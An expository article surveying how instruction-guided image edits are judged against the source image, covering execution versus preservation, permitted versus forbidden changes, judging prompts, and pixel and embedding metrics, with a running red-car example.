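# Judging instruction-guided image edits against the source image

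## The task: change what was asked, keep the rest

Instruction-guided image editing is the task of changing an existing picture according to a written request. A user supplies a photograph and an instruction such as "make the car red", and a program, the editor, should return a picture in which only the car's color has changed. Current editors include Qwen-Image-Edit, Google's Nano Banana, Seedream and the FLUX models from Black Forest Labs. They have become much better at making the requested change, but *PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the observation that editors alter objects that should have stayed the same.

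### What counts as a good edit

Judging an edit takes three inputs, usually called the triplet: the source image (the picture before any change), the instruction, and the output. Without the source, nobody can tell what was lost, and without the instruction, nobody can tell which differences the user wanted. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore designed the automatic scorer in *EditReward* to take all three together.

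Most researchers then split "good" into three qualities. The definitions here follow the guidance that Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *EditHF-1M*, gave to human raters:

- Execution is how fully and accurately the output makes the requested change.
- Preservation is how well the output keeps everything the user did not ask to change, such as a person's identity or the layout of the scene.
- Perceptual quality is how natural and free of visible faults the output looks.

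The three do not all need the same information. *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) writes perceptual quality as a function of the output alone, and execution and preservation as functions of the whole triplet. Preservation needs the instruction because turning a blue car red is damage unless the user asked for it.

Papers divide these qualities differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. Wu and colleagues include "no unprompted changes" in instruction following, so an edit that spoils the background loses marks there rather than under a separate heading. *CheckDistill* (2026) splits preservation into two scores, one for the untouched attributes of the edited object (the car's shape, say) and one for its surroundings. Its execution score also covers whether the edit goes far enough.

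An edit can change too little or too much. Under-editing means making the requested change weakly, partly or not at all. Over-editing means changing parts of the image the instruction did not mention, or making the requested change more strongly than the user asked. A single output can do both. *VeloEdit* (2026) gives the example of "dye her hair red", for which existing editors typically return one fixed intensity of red, whatever shade the user had in mind, and often also change the woman's face or the background.

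### One photograph, four outputs

Suppose four editors receive a photograph of a street with a parked blue car, a wet road and a passer-by, along with the instruction "make the car red". They return the following edits. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are invented for illustration.

| Output | What it shows | Execution | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An unchanged copy of the source | 0 | 1 |
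| B | A car only faintly red | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| C | A red car with a red reflection, all else kept | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| D | A red car, with the street re-lit and the passer-by's face altered | 1 | 0.4 |

A and B are under-edited and D is over-edited. C changes both the car and its reflection, although the instruction names only the car. The reflection is a permitted change (a difference that the instruction requires or entails) because a red car on a wet road has a red reflection. Perceptual quality hardly separates the four, since A is a real photograph and the others could pass for one.

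C is clearly the best. Choosing between B and D is harder, because someone selling the car might choose D, but a friend of the passer-by would not. If edits get a single score, the formula that combines execution and preservation determines which of the two ranks higher.

### Why a text-to-image score is not enough

Text-to-image generators create an image from a description alone, and researchers have built many automatic scorers for them, including CLIPScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. Each takes an image and a text and returns a number for how well they match, or for how much people would like the image given that text. Reusing these scorers for editing would save a lot of work.

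Ma and colleagues use the same request, "make the car red", to explain what goes wrong when a scorer receives only the output and the instruction. Outputs C and D both contain a red car, but so would a picture of a different red car in another town. The scorer cannot establish that the passer-by's face has changed, because neither input contains the original face. The instruction is also a poor fit because it describes a change, while these scorers are designed for descriptions of finished pictures.

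Xu and colleagues compared text-to-image scorers with human rankings of edits. They computed pairwise accuracy, the share of human-ranked pairs that a scorer puts in the same order, where guessing gives 50%. On preservation, CLIPScore reached 46.0%, ImageReward 50.6% and HPSv2 55.7%. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), an old formula that compares two pictures pixel by pixel and ignores their content, reached 67.1%. Access to the source evidently matters more here than a sophisticated scorer. On execution, the text-to-image scorers did only slightly better than on preservation, at 53.8%, 58.5% and 58.5% in the same order.

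Ma and colleagues partly get around this by training a captioner that looks at the source and the instruction and describes the picture the user should get, including the things to keep. For example, it might describe a red car on a wet street and a man in a grey coat walking past. With those captions, the text-to-image scorer HPSv3 beat a purpose-built editing scorer by about nine percentage points at ranking edits on execution. But they acknowledge that text cannot fully encode a person's identity or pixel-accurate preservation. A caption can describe a man in a grey coat but not this particular man's face, which is what D got wrong.

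### How an editor redraws the picture

A person retouching a photograph by hand paints over the car and leaves the other pixels alone. Most current editors generate an entirely new picture and use the source as a guide. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe a typical design, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a small grid of numbers and expands them again, compresses the source.
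2. The editor fills a second grid, meant for the output, with random noise.
3. A large network receives the noisy grid, the source's grid and the instruction, and predicts the direction in which the noisy values should move to become a finished picture.
4. The editor moves the values a little way in that direction and repeats the prediction, often dozens of times.
5. The autoencoder expands the finished grid into an image.

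Developers train the network with flow matching. They take the grid $x$ of a correct output, mix it with noise $\varepsilon$ in some proportion $t$ to get $z_t = (1-t)x + t\varepsilon$, and penalise the squared difference between the network's prediction and the true direction $\varepsilon - x$. Older diffusion editors predict the noise instead, but they redraw the picture in much the same way.

The street reappears in the output because the network has learned from millions of related pictures that outputs resemble their sources, not because any of these steps copies it. Two recent papers identify this as a weakness. *MaskFlow* (2026) points out that instruction-based editors predict the whole image without constraining particular regions. *RAGE* (2026) adds that flow matching learns how one population of pictures maps to another, without marking which parts of a given picture should stay.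 Developers can help by giving the network more information about the source. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes supplying the source twice, as features that capture its meaning, which improved execution of the edit, and as the autoencoder's detailed grid, which improved preservation.

Areas that an edit should leave alone can still change, for two reasons that *Déjà-VAE* (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2026) separates. The autoencoder loses information each time it compresses and expands a picture, and the generating network makes its own changes. The autoencoder's share is easy to measure by running it without any editing. Batifol and colleagues report a PSNR of 31.1 decibels for the FLUX autoencoder and 25.0 for an early Stable Diffusion one. Higher is better, and these figures correspond to typical errors of about 3% and 6% of the full brightness range.

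In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told four editors to change nothing, ten times in a row, and all four drifted from the original image. They also ran the network and the autoencoder in separate loops on two of the editors, and found that the network was the main source of broad shifts in colour, tone and structure, while the autoencoder added a steadier error. However, Libman and colleagues ran fifty do-nothing edits and found that correcting either cause alone left the picture almost as degraded as correcting neither.

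A single edit is enough to cause drift, though repeated edits make it easier to see. In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen-Image-Edit on 1,053 requests for which people had drawn a mask around the area to be edited, and measured the change outside the mask. After one edit at 512 pixels, the PSNR there was 12.1 decibels, an error of about a quarter of the brightness range. At 1,024 pixels, the editor's preferred resolution and so the fairer test, it was 22.3 decibels, or about 8%, on a subset of 160 requests. Both figures probably overstate the change a viewer would notice, because a slight shift or zoom of the whole scene changes pixels along every edge.

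The obvious remedy is to cut the red car out of the output and paste it into the source. Jiang and colleagues also did this, and everything outside the mask stayed bit-for-bit identical. But the mask has to include the reflection in the road, or C becomes a red car with a blue reflection, and it has to exclude the passer-by. In tests with automatically drawn masks and a protected face or text nearby, pasting alone still changed the face or text on 48% of requests. Libman and colleagues avoid masks by relying on the fact that wanted edits are usually strong and local, while drift is usually weak and widespread. This helps with the red car but would not help much with "make it evening", where the wanted change covers the whole picture.

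### Two guidance strengths

The tension between execution and preservation is as old as instruction-guided editing. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, trained an early editor of this kind on 454,445 synthetic examples. A language model wrote the instructions, and an image generator drew the before and after pictures. During training they blanked out the source in 5% of examples, the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%, so that the network could make its prediction with or without each input. When editing, they combined three such predictions:

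$$\tilde{e} = e(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,[\,e(I,\varnothing) - e(\varnothing,\varnothing)\,] + s_T\,[\,e(I,T) - e(I,\varnothing)\,]$$

Here $e$ is the predicted noise, $I$ the source image, $T$ the instruction, and $\varnothing$ a blank input. The first bracket is the change in the prediction from adding the source, and the second is the further change from adding the instruction. If both strengths equal 1, the terms cancel and leave $e(I,T)$, the network's ordinary prediction. Raising $s_I$ increases the influence of the source, and raising $s_T$ increases the influence of the instruction.

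This was the first explicit control over the trade-off between under-editing and over-editing in editors that follow instructions. An earlier method, SDEdit, had a single "strength" setting, but it worked from a full description of the desired picture. With the street photograph, a high $s_I$ tends towards B and a high $s_T$ tends towards D. *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023) described the same behaviour a year later and used the word "over-editing" for the risk of raising $s_T$. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with $s_T$ between 5 and 10 and $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5, and found it worth adjusting both for each picture.

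The InstructPix2Pix paper calls similarity to the source and strength of the edit competing metrics. This is right for a single editor as its setting changes, but the tradeoff differs between editors. For the same strength of edit, InstructPix2Pix kept notably more of the source than SDEdit did. Training data also affected the tradeoff. With a smaller training set, the editor made only subtle changes, and without a filter that removed badly matched training pairs, it kept less of the source. A given editor may have no setting that produces C, in which case a better editor is needed.

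Even so, many editors probably use a poor guidance strength for many images. Atrash and Tirer (2026), in *Instance-Specific Classifier-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion/Flow-Based Editing*, tried a wide range of strengths on 700 images with two editing methods that work from descriptions. For each image, they chose the strength that stayed closest to the source while lowering a score for how well the output matched the text by at most 2%. With one of the methods, FlowEdit, this cut the average perceptual distance from the source from 0.258 to 0.147, and the average text score did not fall. The gain in preservation is large, but it is less certain that execution did not suffer, because the text score is closely related to CLIPScore, which barely beat guessing on execution in the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

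### Preferences, reward models and reinforcement learning

Choosing a setting for every picture by hand is impractical, and choosing it automatically requires a score that ranks C above both B and D. Such scores are usually built from preferences. A preference records which of two outputs for the same source and instruction a person judged better. A reward model is trained, often on many thousands of these records, to give higher scores to the edits people prefer.

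Developers can then use the reward model to improve the editor through reinforcement learning, which *SpatialReward* (Long, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes as trial and error. The editor produces several outputs for a request, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the editor so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores are the algorithm's only information about what people want. Training will therefore push the editor towards leaving pictures alone if the reward model overrates A, and towards repainting the street if it overrates D.

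## Which changes an instruction permits

A red reflection on the wet road and an altered face are both differences from the source, but only the altered face should lower an editor's score. A measure of closeness to the source penalizes both, because it is highest for an unchanged copy and falls with every change, including the one the user asked for.

A better yardstick is closeness to the outputs the user would accept. Write $x$ for the source, $y$ for the output, $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of acceptable outputs, and $d$ for some measure of how much two pictures differ. The quantity to minimise is then not $d(y,x)$ but

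$$d(y,\mathcal{A}) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} d(y,a),$$

the difference between the output and the nearest acceptable picture. Suppose the car fills 10% of the street photograph, its reflection 3% and the passer-by's face 1%, and let $d$ be the share of the picture that differs.

| Output | Distance from the source | Distance from the nearest acceptable output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0% | 13% |
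| Red car, blue reflection | 10% | 3% |
| Red car, red reflection | 13% | 0% |
| Red car, red reflection, altered face | 14% | 1% |

Ranking the edits by distance from the source puts the copy first and the blue reflection above the correct one. Ranking them by distance from the acceptable set corrects both mistakes. The altered face still counts as a smaller error than the blue reflection, which many people would dispute, but that is a fault of counting pixels.

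Real editors have the same problem. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) rated sixteen editors in *GEditBench v2* by comparing their outputs in pairs. GLM-Image had the highest rating for preservation, a point above Nano Banana Pro, but the lowest for execution. They call this an "under-editing" trap, because an editor that barely changes the picture has little chance to damage it.

### Four kinds of difference

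Nobody can list every acceptable output, so evaluators need rules about differences instead. A difference that appears in every acceptable output is required if the instruction states it, and entailed if it follows without a mention. An optional difference appears in some acceptable outputs but not in others, and a forbidden one appears in none. For "make the car red":

- Red paintwork is required.
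- A red reflection in the road is entailed.
- The exact shade of red is optional.
- A new face for the passer-by is forbidden.

The required and entailed differences are the permitted changes, and the optional ones are choices about how to make them. Leaving out either a required or an entailed change is under-editing, although viewers may see a missing entailed change as a quality fault because it leaves the picture inconsistent.

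Over-editing can mean changing the wrong things or changing the right thing too much. The wrong things can include other features of the edited object, as when an edit meant only to turn a car red also makes it a newer model.

A mask around the car helps an evaluator find damage elsewhere in the street, but judging the strength of the edit requires a range of acceptable values. Suppose a user asks for a "slightly warmer" picture and would accept a shift of 5 to 15 units on a warmth slider. An output shifted by $s$ units misses the range by $\max(0,\ 5-s,\ s-15)$. The unchanged copy misses by 5, and a garish orange version at 40 misses by 25. For small requests like this one, doing nothing may be better than overdoing the edit, though it is still a failure.

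### Seven requests for one photograph

The table applies these categories to seven requests for the street photograph, with the car still blue.

| Request | What else has to change | What must stay fixed | Where people may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Remove the car" | Its shadow and reflection disappear, and the kerb behind it appears | The passer-by, the buildings, the light | What was behind the car |
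| "Put the car on a beach" | The light on the car and the reflections in its windows | The model, paint and number plate | Whether the passer-by comes along |
| "Make it evening" | The sky, the shadows and the colours throughout | The objects and their positions, the man's identity | How dark it gets, and whether lamps come on |
| "Turn it into a watercolour" | Texture and edges throughout | The layout, and who and what is in the scene | How closely the face must match |
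| "Make the passer-by sit down" | The folds in his coat, his shadow, the wall behind where he stood | His face, hair and clothes | Whether the editor may add a bench |
| "Make it slightly warmer" | Nothing beyond the small shift in colour | All shapes, objects and textures | How much is "slightly" |
| "Make it look better" | Nothing that follows with certainty | The people and the facts of the scene | Nearly everything else |

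When an edit removes a car, the source photograph doesn't show what was behind it. An empty kerb and a kerb with a bicycle are both consistent with the photograph, though most people would probably object to an invented bicycle. The task definition in GEditBench v2 requires only a plausible reconstruction. This freedom may be one reason removals are hard to judge. Five of the six automatic scorers in the paper matched human judgements of preservation less often on removals than on colour changes. PVC-Judge, which the researchers trained, matched them on 74% of removal pairs and 87% of colour pairs.

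When an instruction changes the background, it is hard to decide how much the subject may change. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), a benchmark for editors and for the models that score them, defines this task as preserving the subject's identity and appearance. Taken literally, this would require a car moved from a wet street to a sunny beach to keep the street's grey light. It seems better to treat new light on the paintwork as implied by the instruction, while still forbidding a change to the paint itself. Someone selling the car might still prefer the old light if it shows the true colour.

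"Make it evening" and "turn it into a watercolour" change nearly every pixel, so it is the content that has to stay fixed. For style transfer, Jiang and colleagues require editors to keep the geometric layout. Their definition of tone transfer, which covers lighting, season and weather, describes what changes but not what stays the same, so the judge has to decide whether the editor may switch on the street lamps. In *Generative Visual Chain-of-Thought for Image Editing*, Yin, Hang and colleagues (2026) built 1.8 million training examples with marked edit regions. They left out style transfer and changes of viewpoint because they were interested in local edits.

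When an instruction changes a person's pose, the editor must redraw the person while keeping them recognisable. The change also moves the boundary between edited and unedited areas. Yin and colleagues note that subtracting one image from the other locates a colour change well but fails for motion. To build training data for their judge, Jiang and colleagues compare the face, hair and body separately and skip any that the instruction changes.

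It is harder to decide whether an edit may add props. One judging prompt in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* penalises any object the instruction did not mention, such as a chair added when only a sitting pose should change. Under a strict reading, the passer-by would have to sit on the wet road, though many users would expect a bench.

When an instruction asks for a change of degree, people disagree about how much change is acceptable. The same benchmark treats light red instead of dark red as a minor flaw and scores the edit 4 out of 5 for execution. That seems reasonable for a named colour, but it would be too generous for "slightly warmer", because only the word "slightly" distinguishes that request from "warmer".

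The instruction "make it look better" permits a very wide range of edits. The closest tasks in GEditBench v2 are portrait beautification, which must leave the person recognisable, and enhancement, which repairs damage such as blur, noise and haze. By analogy, an editor could improve the image quality of a street photograph but should not change the street itself. Even this limit is debatable, because a holidaymaker might be glad to have litter removed from the pavement, though a newspaper could not publish the result.

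### How evaluators write the boundary down

Three recent sets of judging instructions differ on which changes an edit instruction permits. Output C, in which the car and the reflection are red and everything else is unchanged, is a useful test for each.

Jiang and colleagues show a judge the source image, the instruction and two outputs. The judge must identify the intended target of the edit, ignore that target, and pick the output that better preserved the regions "outside the explicit scope of the editing instruction". Among other things, the judge checks whether colour or lighting spilled into regions the edit should not have affected.

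The word "explicit" counts against C because the instruction does not mention the road. A judge that applies it literally would prefer a red car with a blue reflection. A separate quality prompt lists broken shadows and incorrect reflections as defects, so it should favour C, although the judge for that prompt receives only the two outputs, without the source or the instruction. The same entailed change could therefore make C lose the first comparison and win the second.

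This prompt works badly for whole-image edits. If the target of "make it evening" is the entire picture, a judge that ignores the target has nothing left to compare. The paper acknowledges that region masks do not work for such edits, and uses Gemini 3 Pro's comparisons as training examples instead. The judge also returns only the winner, so readers cannot check what it treated as the target. The researchers chose this format after finding that an eight-billion-parameter model became less accurate when it had to explain its choice first.

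*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* makes more of the reasoning visible. Its judge receives a written description of the differences between the source and the output, and then works as follows:

1. It identifies the target and sorts the described differences into intended and unintended ones.
2. It excuses anything that has vanished only because the new content stands in front of it.
3. It looks at the pictures to confirm the remaining unintended changes.
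4. It checks the overall structure, lighting and viewpoint, and gives a mark from 1 to 5.

With this procedure, a reader can trace a lost mark to a particular change. But the prompt exempts only one kind of entailed change, occlusion. It does not mention cast shadows or reflections, and it counts any difference that the instruction does not mention as unintended. A judge who applied this rule literally could give C a 3, the mark for one obvious inconsistency. The description may also be incomplete, which makes a subtly altered face easy to miss. The benchmark skips this check for style transfer, so a watercolour that gained a second pedestrian would lose no marks on it.

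Another prompt in the benchmark covers the edited object itself. The judge lists the changes the instruction permits, picks three to five other features of the object that must stay the same, and compares them in the source and edited images. This should catch an edit that was told only to turn a car red but also made it a newer model. An object that the editor failed to change at all still gets full marks, because a different prompt scores whether the instruction was carried out.

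Some evidence suggests that careful wording helps. The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-8B with two sets of prompts on pairs of edits that people had ranked for preservation. The model agreed with people on 12% of pairs using the prompts from EditScore, an earlier reward model, and on 26% using the new ones. Both figures are well below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because the model often gave both edits the same score. Even with the new prompts, the best model in the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 60%, so clearer rules solve only part of the problem.

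In *VibeEdit*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) train and test an editor that users direct by drawing on the picture. They use yes-or-no questions for both and put each one to the judge separately. For every edit, one of the questions is whether the image "changes only what is necessary for the requested edit". This is probably the best short statement of the boundary in the three sets, because it allows C's reflection.

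Some of the questions test entailed changes directly. The answer is no if an added object lacks an expected shadow or if a removed object's shadow remains. Other questions can penalise entailed changes. For colour changes, an output fails one of the ten questions if the same edit appears on the surrounding background, which is a fair description of C's reflection.

Long shadows create a similar conflict. The judge allows small repairs that touch the edge of the box around a removed lamppost, but the lamppost's shadow may stretch across the whole street. The judge may answer no whether the edit erases the shadow, which changes the surroundings, or leaves it, which makes the removal incomplete. Zhao and colleagues avoided objects with large attached shadows or reflections in their training pairs for addition and removal, so VibeEdit's training probably included few such cases.

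The judge, GPT-5.6-sol, gave the same answer as the majority of human raters on 93% of 947 questions about 100 of VibeEdit's outputs. This figure combines all kinds of question, so it does not show how well the judge handles reflections or long shadows. It also applies only to the five local edits that VibeEdit supports. An edit for "Make it evening" would fail however well it was done, because any change to the global colours counts as a failure under one of the shared questions. No question directly tests whether a change goes further than the user requested.

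### Changes the editor has to work out

Some instructions do not state the required change. If the user asks for the passer-by "a month later", the editor has to know how a person changes in a month. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* includes such tasks about time, cause and effect, chemistry, mathematics and games. RISEBench, an earlier set of 360 cases, also tests edits that require reasoning.

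For these tasks, an edit is correct if it agrees with the facts. The judge first writes down what the correct picture would show, then describes the actual output and compares the two. The prompt supplies some of the facts, for instance that hair grows about 1.2 cm in a month, not 20 cm. The judge uses world knowledge to decide how much change is acceptable, because the instruction doesn't specify it. An incomplete change, such as a half-peeled apple, scores at most 4 out of 5.

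Image-editing models score much lower on the knowledge tasks than on general edits. With English instructions, Nano Banana Pro's score fell from 4.51 out of 5 on general edits to 3.89 on the knowledge tasks, while Qwen-Image-Edit's fell from 4.24 to about 1.7. The size of Qwen-Image-Edit's drop suggests that its main difficulty is inferring what to draw.

Comparing an output with one ideal picture works well for a chess move or a chemical equation, where there is often only one right answer. It works less well for an edit showing the passer-by a month later, because he might have grown a beard or had a haircut. A judge who has written down only the beard may mark the haircut as wrong, although both are acceptable. The knowledge prompt also includes an instruction to ignore lighting and shadows, so physical side effects are again left to the quality check, in which the judge sees only the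 output.

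## Measuring an edit with pixels and image embeddings

A person or a capable model has to apply the judging rules above. A formula is much faster. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Preservation and Modification*, timed several scorers and found that LPIPS, one of the formulas below, took 0.07 seconds per image, while GPT-4o took 11.4 seconds. Papers on editing still commonly report scores from several of these formulas, most of which measure either preservation or execution but not both.

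### What the formulas compute

Write $x$ for the source and $y$ for the output, each with $N$ pixels. Four common measures compare the two pictures position by position:

- Mean squared error averages the squared differences between colour values: $\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_p \lVert x(p)-y(p)\rVert^2$.
- PSNR puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, $10\log_{10}(255^2/\mathrm{MSE})$ decibels for colour values from 0 to 255. Halving the typical error adds 6 decibels, and identical pictures score infinity.
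- SSIM (structural similarity) compares small windows by their average brightness $\mu$, their contrast $\sigma$ and how far their patterns of light and dark vary together, $\sigma_{xy}$. Each window scores $\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants, and SSIM is the average over windows. Identical pictures score 1.
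- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both pictures through a network trained to recognise objects, and adds up the differences between the network's internal features at several layers. Despite its name it is a distance, so identical pictures score 0.

The other measures use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces to summarise a whole picture or text. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, so it gives a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings, while DINO was trained on pictures alone. Below, $E$ is the embedding and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

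- CLIP or DINO image similarity is $\cos(E(x), E(y))$.
- CLIP text similarity is $\cos(E(y), E(t'))$, where $t'$ describes the desired picture, such as "a red car on a wet street". CLIPScore is a rescaled version.
- CLIP directional similarity is $\cos(E(y)-E(x),\ E(t')-E(t))$, where $t$ describes the source. It asks whether the picture changed in the same direction as the description.

The name "CLIP-I" can mean two things. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) uses it to compare the output with the source, so a high score means little has changed. *Instruction-based Image Editing with Planning, Reasoning, and Generation* (2026) uses it to compare the output with a reference edit, a finished example that the dataset supplies, so a high score means the output is close to the right answer.

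### Ranking the four cars

In the same street photograph, the car fills 10% of the image, its reflection 3% and the passer-by's face 1%. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, B's faint repaint shifts the car's pixels by 0.1, while C's full repaint shifts them by 0.4 and its red reflection shifts the road by 0.2. D makes the same changes as C but also shifts the face by 0.2 and the rest of the street by 0.1. PSNR against the source is then infinite for A, which changes nothing, 30.0 decibels for B, 17.6 for C and 15.8 for D. C scores more than 12 decibels below B because it makes the repaint the user asked for, while D's additional damage lowers the score by less than 2 decibels more.

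The orders below are what one would expect from the definitions.

| Measure | Quality it tracks | Expected order |
|---|---|---|
| MSE, PSNR | Preservation of pixel values | A, B, C, D |
| SSIM | Preservation of local patterns of light and dark | A, B, C, D |
| LPIPS | Preservation of visible detail | A, B, C, D |
| CLIP and DINO image similarity | Preservation of content | A, B, C, D |
| CLIP text similarity | Execution | C and D about level, then B, then A |
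| CLIP directional similarity | Mainly execution | Probably C first; A has no score |

None of these tracks perceptual quality, for which *RIDGE* (2026), for example, adds a separate aesthetic score.

Directional similarity comes closest to the right answer, but it handles under-editing badly. A's embedding is the same as the source's, so there is no direction to compare, and software typically returns 0. Cosine similarity also ignores how far the embedding moved, so a faintly red car could score as well as a fully red one. This makes the order of B and D hard to predict.

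### How far whole-image similarity favours a copy

Li, Xu and colleagues tested how strong the bias towards an unchanged copy is. For each request, they compared a good edit, a copy of the source with random noise added, and a new picture that a text-to-image generator made from the instruction. LPIPS favoured the noisy copy every time, DINO similarity in 98% of cases, CLIP image similarity in 87% and plain pixel distance in 83%. CLIPScore had the opposite bias, favouring the new picture in 83% of cases.

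These are extreme cases, and the same measures appear to do better on real edits. The four preservation measures agreed with people on 64% to 70% of pairs of local edits, probably because the editors in that test, which included InstructPix2Pix and DALL-E 2, mostly failed by changing too much. A measure that always scores the smaller change higher will seem accurate when most bad edits change too much, but it would become less accurate as editors made smaller changes. Agreement also depends on the kind of request. CLIPScore agreed with people on only 45% of pairs for local edits but on 82% for global ones, where there is less to preserve.

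*MADI* (2025) reports that DINO similarity is typically very high for local edits and lower for changes to the background or the whole picture. A benchmark's average therefore depends partly on its mix of requests, which makes averages hard to compare.

Comparing the output with a reference edit reduces the bias toward unchanged copies but does not remove it, because many reference edits are themselves very similar to the source. *Attention-Scoped Guidance* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 528 requests from MagicBrush, a dataset of photographs with instructions, masks and reference edits. In 217 of them (41.1%), the reference edit had a CLIP similarity above 0.97 to its own source. An editor that returned the source unchanged would therefore score above 0.97 on those requests, while the paper's proposed method averaged 0.938 over all 528. InstructPix2Pix, at its standard settings,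 scored more than 0.10 below the unchanged copy on 152 requests.

This is because a local edit barely changes the embedding of a whole picture. Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that such similarity "partly rewards doing nothing", and they checked whether their gains came from the easy requests. On the other 311, their method still beat the same editor with ordinary guidance by 0.015. That is reassuring about the method, but a benchmark on which an unedited image scores so well is a poor test for under-editing. *ADIEE* (2025) uses CLIP and DINO only to pick out obvious failures for a training set, because they miss subtle differences between images.

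### Measuring only outside the edit

A better measure of preservation excludes the edited area. In the worked example, PSNR outside the car and its reflection is infinite for C and 19.9 decibels for D, so the requested repaint no longer lowers C's score.

Someone has to draw the mask, however. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-GRPO*, who trained editors with separate rewards for the edited and unedited regions, automated this step for their evaluation:

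1. A language model reads the instruction and extracts a description of the target, such as "the car".
2. SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, segments the target in the source and again in the output.
3. The union of the two outlines becomes the edit region, and everything else is the unedited region.
4. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare the source and the output in the unedited region only. A further measure, the unchanged ratio, is the share of pixels there whose red, green and blue values differ by less than 20 in total.

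Segmenting both the source and the edited image matters when an object moves or changes shape. If a car moves, for example, the mask has to cover both its old and new positions.

The protocol excludes changes of style, text and tone, because SAM3 cannot outline a clear local region for them. It also drops a request if the unedited region covers less than 5% of the picture, which suggests a global edit, or if the edit region covers less than 1%, which usually means SAM3 missed the object. The preservation score therefore leaves out requests such as "make it evening" and "turn it into a watercolour", as well as edits to very small objects.

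Masking can still penalize changes that the edit entails. An outline of "the car" probably leaves out its reflection. With that mask, the correct red reflection in C lowers its PSNR to 28.8 decibels, while a red car with a blue reflection still has an infinite PSNR. The mask also depends on the output. If an editor makes the car twice as large, the mask grows with it, and the PSNR leaves out the part of the street that the car now covers.

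Embeddings work with masks too. *I2I-Bench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes DINO similarity outside the edit region. Across editors, this similarity correlated at 0.90 with how often people preferred each editor's preservation, compared with 0.77 for a vision-language model used alone. But *I2I-Bench* compared only four editors on each quality, so one unusual editor could change either correlation a lot.

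### When a better background means a weaker edit

Masking doesn't address under-editing, because an editor that hardly changes the car can still preserve the background perfectly. A control experiment in *Attention-Scoped Guidance* shows how a perfectly preserved background can be misleading.

InstructPix2Pix normally applies its text and image guidance uniformly across the picture. Li, Zhou and colleagues vary the strength of each by area, using the editor's attention to find the areas the instruction refers to. They weaken the text guidance outside those areas, so that less of the edit leaks into the background, and strengthen the image guidance inside them.

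For the control, Li and colleagues removed the map and used one fixed pair of strengths everywhere. By background PSNR alone, the control beat the full method by 0.27 decibels. But its CLIP text similarity was lower by 0.27 points for the whole picture and 0.33 for the edited area, on a scale where the editors in the paper scored between 21 and 27. They call the better background "consistent with under-editing". The control probably kept more of the street because it also changed the car less.

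The same reading applies to some of the paper's main results. The full method's background PSNR was 0.58 decibels higher than that of InstructDiffusion, the best earlier editor on this measure, but its two text scores were 0.34 and 0.30 points lower. The comparison with the editor it builds on is more convincing, because background PSNR rose by 0.79 decibels while the text scores fell by only 0.04 and 0.13 points.

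These decibel differences look small partly because the benchmark's average includes requests with no background to compare. These make up 529 of the 700 requests, and each receives a fixed 100 decibels. Averaged over only the other 171, the control's advantage rises from 0.27 decibels to about 1.1.

### Estimating the ideal edit

Because preservation scores favour B and execution scores tolerate D, a single measure that ranks C highest would be useful. Directional similarity uses both the source and the text, and the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) calls it arguably the most critical metric for this task. But in *Preserve or Modify?* (CVPR 2025), Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2024) found that it often scored an excessively modified picture above a good edit. This happened on 63% of the 100 requests in the TEdBench dataset and on 35% of 1,053 requests from MagicBrush. They also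 tried weighted averages of a preservation measure and CLIP text similarity, but these often lowered agreement with human judgments.

Their alternative, AugCLIP, estimates the embedding of an ideal edit and measures how close the output comes to it:

1. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, lists visual attributes of the source and of the desired picture.
2. CLIP turns each attribute into an embedding. An attribute gets more weight if it resembles the others in its own list and less if it resembles those in the opposite list.
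3. A linear classifier finds the boundary $w^\top z + b = 0$ that best separates the source attributes from the target attributes.
4. The ideal edit is the source's embedding plus the smallest shift that reaches the boundary, $v = -\frac{w^\top E(x)+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$.
5. The score is $\cos(E(y),\ E(x)+v)$.

This is like measuring the distance to the nearest acceptable output, but with one estimated point in place of the whole set of acceptable pictures. An unchanged copy falls short of that point, and a picture that ignores the source lands away from it.

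Kim and colleagues tested whether each measure scored a good edit above both a near-copy of the source and a new image generated from the text. AugCLIP did so on 89% of MagicBrush requests and 57% of TEdBench requests, compared with 60% and 35% for directional similarity and 0% and 9% for LPIPS. Surprisingly, plain CLIP image similarity reached 81% on MagicBrush, although Li, Xu and colleagues had found that it usually scored a noisy copy of the source above the edit. The two papers altered the source in different ways, so the results of such tests evidently depend on what the near-copy looks like. An exact copy of the source would still score higher than every edit on CLIP image similarity.

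AugCLIP agreed with human choices on 88%, 83% and 86% of questions in three surveys, which is encouraging, but each survey had fewer than 40 questions. Plain CLIP image similarity agreed on 85%, 73% and 86%, so AugCLIP was clearly ahead in only one survey.

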